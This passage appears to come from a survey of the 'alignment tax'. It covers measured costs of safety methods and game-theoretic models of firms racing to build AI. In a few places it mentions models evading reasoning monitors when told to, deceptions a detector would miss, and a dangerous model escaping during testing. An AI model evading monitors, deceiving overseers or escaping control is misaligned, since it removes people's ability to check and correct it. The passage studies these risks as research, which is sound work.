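A developer that wants to keep the check may therefore have to limit some kinds of training, use its monitors less than it could, and turn down more efficient designs. Fortune (2026) covered reports that OpenAI had used looped Transformers in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. A looped Transformer runs its calculations through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its thinking without writing anything down.

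Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since rivals could copy the design and take it further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project made this point to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Without a standard, a company that keeps its models' reasoning readable gives up efficiency that its competitors can still use.

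OpenAI says preserving readable reasoning is a core goal of its research. But Gizmodo, quoting the company's own tests, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow Astra's reasoning compared with earlier models. It also notes that Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper calling such monitoring valuable but fragile. OpenAI responds that the weaknesses appeared largely when testers told the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions.

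The loss of ability that comes with readable reasoning may vary a lot. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that, in small open models, the link between ability and readable reasoning was weak and changed direction from one subject to another. In one 4-billion-parameter model, more readable reasoning went with worse mathematics but better coding. One training run on following instructions produced very readable reasoning and a large drop in performance. Results from models this small are weak evidence about Astra, but they suggest that the tradeoff between readability and ability is not fixed.

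### Rising with capability or falling with practice

The measured costs do not follow a single trend.

| Method | Year | Model | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt of example conversations | 2021 | Anthropic models up to 52 billion parameters | Small models code worse; the two largest code better |
| Human feedback | 2022 | Models up to 52 billion parameters | Severe losses in small models; none in the 13- and 52-billion models |
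| Short refusals | 2025 | s1.1-32B | 30.9 points of reasoning accuracy |
| Reasoned refusals | 2025 | s1.1-32B | 7.1 points of reasoning accuracy |
| Classifiers, prototype | 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 44% of traffic refused |
| Classifiers, improved | 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 23.7% more computation; 0.38 points more refusals |
| Classifiers, successor | 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% of the earlier system's computation; 0.05% of traffic refused |

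Safety methods tend to cost less once developers have worked on them for a while. The classifiers are the clearest case, because their cost fell while the models they guarded became more capable. As in an ongoing security problem, new attacks raised the cost before engineering lowered it.

New kinds of capability can bring the tax back, though. It seemed to have disappeared in large models by 2022, but it reappeared in 2025 when Huang and colleagues trained reasoning models to refuse harmful questions. Of their three models, the one that gained most from reasoning training also became the most willing to answer such questions, and it lost the most capability when they trained it to refuse. Three models built from one base are too few to establish a trend, but the result is what one would expect if the tax rose with capability.

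Low figures can also reflect what a company was willing to accept. Sharma and colleagues first limited how many harmless requests their classifiers could refuse, then chose the settings that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. The 0.38 points therefore partly reflect the limits they chose. The prototype's 44% is a better indication of what was lost by putting safety first with the methods of that time, and a company that could not reduce such a figure would be more likely to weaken the safeguard than to publish the result.

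These measurements cannot be added into one total. Christiano guessed that society could handle a 10% gap in overall efficiency, and a 24% increase in computation can be compared directly with that figure. To compare a seven-point loss on an exam, researchers would first have to find out how much more computation the safer model needs to regain those points, which is the measure Leike preferred.

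### Why these prices say little about very hard alignment

All of these methods work at least partly on present models, but most of them address a different problem from the one that makes alignment hard. Classifiers and refusal training stop people from using a model to do harm, and a developer would need some such protection even if its model had no harmful goals.

Developers do not yet have the methods that the upper levels of Martin's scale call for, so nobody can measure what those methods cost. With a pause or a limit on capability, a developer mainly loses time and its position relative to rivals. The size of that loss depends on what rivals do in the meantime, so tests of a single model cannot measure it.

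Anthropic's probe offers a hint about the middle of the scale, where developers would have to detect deception inside the model. It shows that reading a model's internal activity can take almost no extra compute, so a deception detector might take just as little to run. But Anthropic could train its probe on many conversations labeled as harmful or harmless. To build a deception detector the same way, developers would need reliable examples of a highly capable model deceiving them, and they would not have noticed the most successful deceptions.

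## How the cost of safety changes the incentive to defect

A company's gain from dropping an expensive safeguard depends on what its rivals do. The simplest example has two developers and changes only the cost of safety.

Suppose two companies sell competing AI systems in a market worth 100 a year, and each decides every year whether to take a safety measure. If they make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one skips the measure, its product is a little better and it gets 55. Each company that skips creates an independent 20% chance of a disaster that would wipe out both companies' sales for the year, so the chance is 36% when both skip. The table uses these invented numbers to show one company's expected earnings, minus the cost of the measure if it takes it.

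| Cost of the measure | Both take it | Only the rival skips | Only this company skips | Both skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47 | 33 | 44 | 32 |
| 5 | 45 | 31 | 44 | 32 |
| 10 | 40 | 26 | 44 | 32 |
| 20 | 30 | 16 | 44 | 32 |

At a cost of 3, a company earns more by taking the measure whatever its rival does. The danger to its own sales is reason enough. At a cost of 5, its best choice is to do whatever the rival does, so both taking the measure is an equilibrium and so is both skipping it. Which of the two they reach depends on trust. If q is the probability that the rival takes the measure, a company should take it when

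45q + 31(1 − q) > 44q + 32(1 − q),

which means when q is above 50%. At a cost of 5.5, the company has to be 75% sure of its rival, and beyond 6 no amount of trust is enough. From there up to 18, each company earns more by skipping, although both would earn more if neither did. Above 18, the two companies are better off if both skip, and only people outside them have a reason to want the measure.

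Researchers who disagree about the AI race often disagree about which of these rows describes it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, as in the row for a cost of 10, where defecting is the better choice whatever the other side does. In its model, each country cares only about its own capability minus a multiple of its opponent's. That formula leaves out the harm from a disaster, so once alignment slows capability growth, it follows almost automatically that countries will cut alignment to the bare minimum. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes newer work, by Katzke and Futerman and by Young, that treats the race as a trust dilemma because racing makes war and loss of control more likely. This matches the row for a cost of 5, where each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

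So far the measure has cost only money. If it also delays the product, a rival gains more by skipping it. Suppose the measure costs 3 and the delay lets a company that skips it alone get 65 of the market instead of 55. That company can then expect 52, compared with 47 if both take the measure. Without the delay, both companies would have taken the measure even with no trust between them, but with the delay neither will.

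The threat of retaliation that Askell and colleagues describe can still keep companies taking the safety measure when they compete repeatedly. Suppose each company takes the measure for as long as the other does, and stops for good once the other skips it. If the measure costs 10, a company that skips it gains 4 in the first year and loses 8 in every later year. Neither company then gains by skipping if, each year, there is at least a one-in-three chance that the competition will last another year. If the measure costs 15, the company gains 9 in the first year and loses only 3 in every later year, so the chance has to be at least 75%. The more safety costs, the more likely the competition must be to continue for retaliation to deter skipping. Askell and colleagues add that very rapid progress in AI could turn the race into something closer to a single encounter, with no later rounds in which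 to retaliate.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race that happens only once.

Each of n teams has a random level of capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

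Full safety always reduces a team's capability by one point. How much one point matters depends on μ, the range over which capabilities vary. If they vary over ten points, dropping safety will rarely change who wins. If they vary over half a point, a team with no safety is certain to beat a rival with full safety. Lowering μ therefore has the same effect as increasing the amount of capability that safety takes away.

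Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and all of them choose the same safety, s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than seeing a rival win. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it x/n. The gain and the loss are equal when

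s = μ/(en),

and teams choose full safety if this comes to 1 or more.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the cases where each team knows only its own capability and where every team knows everyone's. The table applies their formulas to a starting case with two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, then changes one thing at a time.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
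|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Safety half as expensive (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Safety twice as expensive (μ = 0.5) | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The chance of disaster rises with the cost of safety, whatever the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. Enmity determines how much a team wants to win, and without it no team would cut corners. Adding teams usually increases the danger, because each team is then less likely to be the one whose AI causes the disaster and so gives less weight to its own recklessness. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when teams know only their own capability and capabilities vary widely. Only weak teams take risks then, and adding teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins.

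Their most surprising result is that knowing the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and the highest safety level it can choose and still win is its lead divided by the enmity. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can choose a safety of 0.3. The next team could overtake it only by dropping its own safety to zero, which would make disaster certain. A leader that is barely ahead has to give up almost all safety to win. This supports Christiano's exception for a project with a long lead, but the exception disappears quickly as the lead shrinks.

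Later work has weakened the result about knowledge. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that revealing capabilities may reduce competition if countries learn they are far apart, but that it also has an opposing effect. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) summarises an earlier version of that paper as finding that openness reduces risk in most races, except highly rivalrous ones where cutting corners almost guarantees victory, meaning that the cost of safety is very high.

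Armstrong and colleagues recommend directing research toward approaches that offer little reward for taking risks, which amounts to choosing technologies with a low alignment tax. They think this might be the best option, since the technology largely determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness.

### A tax that grows with capability

In Armstrong's model a unit of safety costs the same however advanced the technology is. Jensen and colleagues let the price depend on what the developer has built. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety, with these results:

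- performance = B × (computing power spent on it)^β
- odds of avoiding a disaster = A × (computing power spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive each kind of spending is, while α and β measure how well that spending scales. The exponent θ is the safety tax. When θ is zero, a more capable system is no harder to make safe, and when θ is large, each improvement in performance undoes some of the safety work. A negative θ would mean that better systems are easier to make safe, as they might be if customers wanted only safe ones.

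Jensen and colleagues use values of 0.5 for α and β in their main illustration, so both kinds of output grow with the square root of computing power. A developer that doubles its spending on both safety and performance then multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). The odds don't change when θ is 1. When θ is 2, they fall by about 29%, which would raise a 10% chance of disaster to about 14%. At that value of θ, the developer would have to quadruple its spending on safety to double its spending on performance without adding danger.

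In this model, each developer's chance of winning depends on its share of total performance, and a disaster harms every developer. Jensen and colleagues solved for the equilibria by computer and found that when θ is low, developers stay safe even if they are close rivals. When θ is high, which they consider more likely, bringing rivals closer together encourages them to cut corners. In that case, a regulator would do better to spend its money helping the more productive developer pull ahead.

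They also examined developers who disagree about A, meaning how expensive safety is. A developer that thinks safety is expensive takes more care, but the calculations support subsidising it only when it is much more cautious than its rivals. Helping a slightly more cautious developer often makes a disaster more likely. Close rivals increase the danger only when the tax is high, so Christiano's argument needs both close rivals and a high tax.

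### Speed against danger

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the cost of safety partly as lost time. Two developers race through W stages of development. A safe developer pays a cost c at each stage and moves at a speed of 1, while an unsafe one avoids that cost and moves s times as fast (s > 1). At each stage the two share a small benefit b in proportion to their speed. Whoever finishes first wins a large prize B, which they split if they finish together. A developer that is unsafe throughout loses everything with probability p.

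Han and colleagues study which behaviour takes over in a simulated population of 100 developers who meet in pairs. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing better rather than calculate the best strategy, and occasionally one tries something else.

Their main results are for short races, in which the prize is far larger than anything a developer can earn along the way. In their standard example the prize is 10,000 and the race has 100 stages, so the prize is worth 100 a stage, compared with 4 for b and 1 for c. At that scale b and c hardly matter. If two safe developers get 1 each, the other results are approximately:

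- A safe developer with an unsafe rival gets 0, because the rival takes the prize.
- An unsafe developer with a safe rival gets 2s(1 − p). It wins the whole prize instead of half, s times as soon, if it avoids disaster.
- Two unsafe developers get s(1 − p) each.

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when 1 > s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/s. To find out which behaviour spreads, Han and colleagues compare how well each does on average against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If safe play does better, then in a large population it is more likely to take over from unsafe play than the reverse. This happens when 1 + 0 > 2s(1 − p) + s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

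When p is above 1 − 1/(3s), safe play is better for both developers and it spreads. When p is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), safe play is still better for both, but unsafe play spreads. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone and see it as the only region where a short race needs regulation. When p is below 1 − 1/s, unsafe play spreads and is also better for both developers.

If p stays fixed while s rises, the model quantifies the second link in the argument, from cost to defection. The table assumes a disaster probability of 0.8 and sets each developer's payoff at 100 when both are safe.

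| Speed advantage | Lower limit, 1 − 1/s | Upper limit, 1 − 1/(3s) | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 60 | 30 | Safe play spreads |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 120 | 60 | Dilemma |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 240 | 120 | Unsafe play spreads and both prefer it |

Every row has the same level of danger and differs only in how long safety takes. At this level of danger, safe play stops spreading once the speed advantage passes about 1.7, and developers prefer joint recklessness to joint safety once it passes 5.

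The incentive to defect varies within the dilemma zone. With p at 0.8, two safe developers are in equilibrium as long as the speed advantage is below 2.5, because a developer that defects alone gets less than the 100 it would get by staying safe. But as safety becomes costlier, each developer needs more trust in the other. At a speed advantage of 1.5, a developer should stay safe if it thinks its rival is more than 43% likely to do the same. This threshold rises to 67% at 2 and 100% at 2.5. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which uses its own payoffs, also finds a wide range of danger levels, from about 0.52 to 0.92, where all-safe and all-unsafe are both equilibria.

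### How far to trust the limits

In the lower region, developers willingly accept an 80% chance of losing everything because of how the model counts time. Han and colleagues average the prize over the stages a developer takes to reach it, so finishing in a sixth of the time makes the prize worth six times as much. The size of the speed advantage matters in this model only because developers value an early finish. If they cared only about winning, an unsafe developer with a safe rival would get the whole prize with probability 1 − p, whatever its speed. Safe play would then spread whenever p was above two-thirds, and two unsafe developers would never be better off than two safe ones.

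That weakens the numbers more than the general point. In Han's model, developers start level, so even a tiny speed advantage wins. In practice, companies start in different places, and a larger speed advantage lets a company overtake from further behind. In Armstrong's model, which ignores time, costlier safety raises the risk for that reason.

These limits also assume two developers. With N developers, the upper limit becomes 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, and the lower limit doesn't change. When the speed advantage s is 1.5, the upper limit is 0.78 for two developers, 0.88 for three and 0.94 for five. Adding a third developer therefore moves the safest row of the table into the dilemma zone. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, who will win.

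Retaliation, which helped the two companies in the repeated market, does little in a short race. Han and colleagues included developers that start safe and then copy their rival's last move. By the time such a developer responds, the unsafe one is already ahead and will take the prize. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), which also tests sanctions and rewards, points out how much this differs from ordinary repeated dilemmas, where such strategies promote cooperation.

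In very long races, the effect is almost reversed. If the prize is so distant that the benefit from each stage matters more, the speed advantage no longer affects whether two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones, and the money cost of safety matters again. When nobody detects unsafe behaviour, developers that copy their rivals can hold out against unsafe ones if the danger, p, is above c/b. With a benefit of 4 a stage, raising the cost from 1 to 1.5 raises this threshold from 25% to 37.5%. Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones only when p is above 2c/b, or 50% at the lower cost. At that cost, safe play can therefore spread when p is between 25% and 50%, even though the developers would earn more by taking risks. Han and colleagues suggest that regulators might then encourage risk-taking.

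Which case applies to AI depends on what companies think they are racing for. A company that keeps selling slightly better models is in something like the long race, and a 1% increase in computing costs will matter to it about as much as any other 1%. But a company that expects the first superintelligence to decide the whole competition is in the short race. It will hardly notice the extra computing costs, but a safety measure that takes six months could make it lose.

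The original model also assumes that every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) tests the same race on networks. On a regular grid, where everyone had the same number of competitors, almost nothing changed. When a few developers had many competitors and most had few, unsafe behaviour became much rarer for almost all combinations of speed and danger. This is only mildly reassuring for advanced AI, because the handful of leading companies all compete with one another, which is closer to the original model.

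### What the models leave out

All three models include only the developers' own gains and losses. When Han and colleagues say that unsafe play is better in the lower region, they mean better for the developers on average. They also tested a version where a disaster destroys the safe rival's earnings too, and in short races it hardly changed the results, since a safe developer that has lost the race has almost nothing left to lose. Including harm to everyone else would matter a great deal. In the table's last row, two unsafe developers together expect 240, and two safe ones together get 200. If a single disaster with an 80% chance of happening hit both unsafe developers, it would cancel that advantage by doing only 50 of harm to the rest of the world, in the same units. The kind of disaster that worries alignment researchers would do far more harm, so the developers' interests and the public's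 conflict most sharply in the lower region.

The models also leave out changes in what developers know about risk and safety. Developers in Han's population learn which strategy does better, but p and s stay fixed, so they can't discover from an accident that the danger was greater than they thought, or make safety quicker through research. Anthropic's classifiers became much cheaper to run in about a year, which in a model like this would move a developer back toward the region where safe play spreads. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they also leave out the possibility that discovered recklessness might damage public trust and lengthen the race for everyone.

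The most important omission for the overall argument is a link between the cost of safety and the danger of going without it. In the table, the speed advantage rises while p stays at 0.8, but harder alignment would probably raise both. In Armstrong's model, a team without any safety always causes a disaster, so that danger is already at its maximum. Jensen's model can represent harder alignment as a lower A or a higher θ, but neither change separates the cost of safety from the risk of going without it.

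Under Han's upper limit, safe play spreads when 3s(1 − p) is less than 1. If harder alignment doubles the speed advantage s, the chance of avoiding a disaster, 1 − p, must fall by about half for safe play to keep spreading. In the table's safe case, the speed advantage is 1.5 and p is 0.8. A speed advantage of 3 would require p to be above 0.89, and one of 6 would require it to be above 0.94. A newer model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), allows both the danger and the rate of safety progress to vary.

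## When danger outweighs the cost of restraint

Harder alignment can slow safe development and make unsafe development more dangerous. The economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia combine both effects in one model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a paper dated 24 September 2026, shortly after Amodei proposed pacing. They ask when two firms that care only about profit would hold back without a government forcing them to.

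### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold is the level of capability that existing safety work can handle. It rises at a steady rate g, between 0 and 1, which neither firm can influence. If g is 0.5, safety work keeps up with a firm that develops at half speed.

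Danger depends only on the more capable firm. There is no risk while that firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, which may stay constant or increase as the leader gets further ahead of safety. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because the models firms have already built stay above the threshold until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

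Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns

profit = e^(αA − βB).

α measures how much a firm gains from its own capability, and β measures how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together. Firms discount future profits at a rate r, which is higher for more impatient firms. Development is free, and a paused firm keeps earning from its existing models, so a firm that paces itself gives up only growth.

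For example, if α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and one unit of time is ten years, a firm racing against a stationary rival increases its profits by about 22% a year, and two firms racing together increase theirs by about 10% a year. A hazard of 0.7 means a 7% chance of disaster each year.

### The two cutoffs

Fudenberg and Koh compare two simple patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing pattern, firms that are level race up to the safety threshold and then advance along it at speed g. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader does whatever is best for itself, which often means slowing down to let the other firm do so.

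The hazard may change during a race, and the effective hazard summarises it in one number. It is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth exactly as much to the firms as it is under the actual, changing hazard. If the hazard is a constant λ, the effective hazard is also λ.

With a constant hazard, three values decide the outcome. Each is the total a firm can expect, as a multiple of its current profit rate:

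- Both firms pace: 1 / (r − g(α − β))
- Both firms race: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)
- A leader paces while its rival races: 1 / (r + β − gα), for as long as it is still ahead

Pacing together is worth more than racing together when λ, the danger that pacing avoids, exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), the joint growth that it gives up. Below this cutoff, pacing cannot last. A firm that races always earns at least as much as it would if both raced, because its rival can't overtake it, and that is already more than it earns by pacing.

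The other cutoff, (1 − g)α, applies when a leader has reached the threshold and knows that its rival will race whatever it does. If the leader slows to the pace of safety, it removes the danger for as long as it is ahead, but loses some of its own growth. The loss is larger than when both firms slow down, because the rival keeps gaining on it, so this cutoff is higher. Above it, the leader would still rather pace for a while.

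Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem follows from these comparisons, with the effective hazard in place of λ:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not.

The example shows all three results.

| Safety progress (g) | Hazard | Cutoffs | Both pace | Both race | Leader paces, rival races | Equilibria |
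|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 and 1.0 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.333 | Both |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 and 1.6 | 0.357 | 0.370 | 0.278 | Racing |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.8 and 1.6 | 0.357 | 0.270 | 0.278 | Pacing |

### Cost and danger push in opposite directions

At a hazard of 0.7, slowing safety progress from 0.5 to 0.2 makes pacing impossible to sustain, because firms have to give up more growth to avoid the same danger. The argument that harder alignment weakens cooperation is therefore correct in this model as long as only the cost rises. If the hazard then rises from 0.7 to 1.7, pacing becomes an equilibrium again and racing stops being one, even though safety progress is still slow.

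Dividing the hazard by 1 − g gives a ratio that weighs danger against the cost of restraint. Pacing is possible when this ratio is at least α − β, and universal racing is ruled out when it is above α. If harder alignment lowers g from 0.5 to 0.2, the hazard has to rise by 60%, from 0.7 to 1.12, to keep the ratio the same.

Slower safety progress has a limited effect, however, because 1 − g can never exceed 1. Even if safety work stops completely, the cutoffs in the example rise no higher than 1 and 2. A hazard above 2, roughly an 18% chance of disaster each year, therefore rules out universal racing no matter how slow safety progress is. The hazard has no upper limit. In the model by Han and colleagues, by contrast, the speed advantage from skipping safety could grow without limit, so a large enough advantage could always outweigh a given level of danger.

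The cost of restraint is capped here because a paused firm keeps its current profits, but the cap rises with the value of capability. Suppose racing against a stationary rival would double a firm's profits every year, and its rival's progress hurts it half as much as its own helps. With g at 0.2, pacing then requires about a 24% chance of disaster within a year, and ruling out racing requires about 43%. Firms that expect such growth could keep racing despite risks that nearly everyone else would consider intolerable.

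The hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's model also counts only disasters that put both firms out of business, so an accident that killed many people but left both operating would add nothing to it. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about harm to others.

### Faster safety progress and patience

If the hazard grows as firms get further ahead of safety, slower safety progress makes racing more dangerous as well as making pacing costlier. The leader pulls away from the threshold faster, so it spends more of the race where the hazard is high. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by 6.4 for each unit the leader is past the threshold. When g falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the effective hazard rises from 0.90 to 1.24. This 38% increase offsets only part of the 60% increase in the cutoffs.

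Fudenberg and Koh prove that this holds generally, as long as the hazard does not accelerate as the gap widens. Faster safety progress therefore favours pacing. It makes a race somewhat safer, but it also lets a pacing firm grow almost as fast as a racing one, and the second effect is at least as strong as the first.

Very fast safety progress does not always end racing, though. When the hazard is constant, both cutoffs fall towards zero as g approaches 1. But when the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, some racing equilibria survive, because racing firms get only slightly ahead of safety and the danger stays small for a long time.

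Patience matters only if the hazard grows, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous part of the race, which raises the effective hazard. The same danger can therefore lead to any of three outcomes, depending on how far ahead firms look. With the growing hazard above and g at 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. An r of 8 gives an effective hazard of about 0.41, which is too low for permanent pacing. An r of 3 gives 0.90, which allows both permanent pacing and universal racing, and an r of 2 gives 1.12, which is too high for universal racing.

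### Firms that have already gone too far

All of these results assume that the firms start at or below the safety threshold. Firms that start above it have to wait for safety to catch up, and meanwhile they lose growth and remain exposed to the danger. If the wait is too long, they prefer to race.

By the same formulas, with g at 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.7, two level firms will pause only if safety can catch up within about eight months. If it would take longer, they race forever. The pacing pattern is still an equilibrium in this case because it includes racing once the gap is too wide.

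A higher hazard makes firms more willing to wait, up to a point. With g at 0.2, they will wait about 2.0 years at a hazard of 1.7 and about 3.2 years at a hazard of 5. At a hazard of 20, they will wait only 2.2 years, because they expect a disaster before safety arrives and would rather collect what profits they can. Danger therefore deters firms from crossing the threshold much more reliably than it brings them back. This matters for AI if, as many alignment researchers believe, developers are already building systems they don't know how to make safe.

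A large lead can also make restraint less likely. In the race described by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader could use its lead to work on safety and still win. Here, a leader that slows down lets its rival catch up and loses the extra profit of being ahead. With g at 0.5 and a hazard of 0.7, a leader at the threshold will race forever if its lead is more than about a year of full-speed development. A leader at the threshold will pace regardless of the size of its lead only above the upper cutoff.

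### Why one firm cannot secure pacing alone

Between the cutoffs, both firms do better if they pace, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of a leader that is at the threshold and slightly ahead of its rival. If the rival will pace after catching up, the leader gains by slowing down to wait for it. If the rival will race regardless, the leader gets only a brief period of safety by slowing down, and then must race without its lead. It earns 0.3396 times its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start.

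The loss is only 1.5%, so a small chance that the rival would follow could make pacing worth trying. But the model assumes each firm knows how its rival will respond, and it doesn't explain how the two would move from a racing equilibrium to a pacing one.

Suppose both firms pace, with the threat that both will race forever if either one departs from the pace. Fudenberg and Koh show that, for a wide range of profit formulas, this threat sustains pacing whenever pacing is worth at least as much as racing, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. The threat is believable because, once one firm is racing, the other does best by racing too.

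Cooperation that depends on such threats can still be unsafe. If firms discount the future lightly, they may be able to do better than pacing by taking turns at risky development, with one racing while the other waits. This happens between the cutoffs when r + λ is less than α. In the example, a hazard of 0.7 and an r of 1.2, equivalent to discounting profits by 12% a year, would be enough. Both firms would be better off, but everyone else would face a danger that pacing avoids.

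Fudenberg and Koh also put an upper limit on the probability of disaster in any equilibrium that starts with the firms level at the threshold. The proof requires g > 0.5 and r > α, so it doesn't cover the slowest safety progress or this kind of turn-taking, which needs r < α.

### When firms hide their progress

Companies usually know more about their own unreleased AI systems than their rivals do. In another version of the model, a firm's new capability stays hidden for a fixed period, L, before release. The capability becomes visible to the rival and starts to affect profits and danger only when it is released.

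A firm that secretly breaks a pacing arrangement can race for a period L before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of L × (1 − g). If the rival then races too, both go at full speed and the lead never closes. A longer delay makes cheating more profitable, so pacing survives only if L is short enough.

For the example with g at 0.5, these are the longest delays at which pacing is still an equilibrium:

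| Hazard | Chance of disaster per year | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below 5% | Pacing fails at any delay |
| 0.55 | 5% | 5 months |
| 0.7 | 7% | 2 years |
| 0.9 | 9% | 6 years |
| 1.0 or more | 10% or more | Any delay |

AI companies usually keep their models private for months rather than years, so by these figures secrecy would be a problem only when the hazard is just above the lower cutoff. The delays would be shorter in a faster-growing industry, because the firm gains more from each month of undetected racing. The version also assumes that a hidden model is harmless until release, but a dangerous model can do damage or escape while its developer is still testing it.

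Hidden progress weakens the upper cutoff as well. When firms start level and cannot see each other's current work, racing together is an equilibrium at every hazard level. A firm that slows down while its rival races loses profit without reducing the danger, because the rival becomes the leader and sets the hazard for both. High danger makes pacing possible here, but does not guarantee that firms already racing will stop.

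Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. This would shorten the delay, which makes pacing possible over a wider range of hazards.

### Why rivals might rush regardless of the danger

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) concludes nearly the opposite. He argues that a shared catastrophe does not affect when rivals deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all human cognitive work), and that greater danger only makes their decision worse.

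His model concerns the last step of a race. Two players can each deploy a system worth V. Deployment costs I, and the system is aligned with probability π. If it isn't, a disaster costs both players D, whoever deployed it. In its simplest form the winner takes everything, and the payoffs are:

- Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster is the same whether or not a player deploys, so it cancels when the player compares the two options. Deploying is better whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how large D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. He contrasts it with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive.

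Suppose that I = 10 and π = 0.8. A player prefers deploying to being second once V passes 12.5. If D is 100, deployment has a positive expected value only once V passes 37.5. Between these two values, the player deploys to avoid being second, even though it expects a loss. Tan calls this interval the suicide region. If D rises to 1,000, the region extends from 12.5 to 262.5.

The result depends on what the player thinks will happen if it waits. Tan compares deploying with letting the rival deploy, but it is also possible that neither deploys and both get nothing. Deploying has a negative expected value throughout the suicide region, so a player who was certain that its rival would wait would wait too. Tan accepts this in his discussion of monitoring, where he expects a leader to put safety first once it can verify that its rival is far from being able to deploy.

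The danger affects a player's choice again as soon as there is some chance that its rival will wait. Suppose V is 30 and a player who deploys always gets there first. The table shows how confident a player must be that its rival will wait before it prefers to wait too.

| | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying first | −6 | −186 |
| Rival deploys | −20 | −200 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |
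| Confidence needed to wait | 70% | 7% |

When the disaster is ten times worse, the suicide region gets wider, but a player within it needs only a tenth as much confidence that its rival will hold back in order to do the same. Tan's conclusion that danger has no effect is therefore correct for a player who is sure that its rival will deploy, but it fails quickly as that certainty weakens.

Similarly, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that is level with a committed racer gains nothing by slowing down, however great the hazard. The two papers differ mainly in whether they treat the rival's haste as given. Tan makes the same distinction in discussing a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, a research organisation. They found that restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that they describe players choosing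 before the race begins, whereas in his model the race is under way and the opponent is already accelerating by default.

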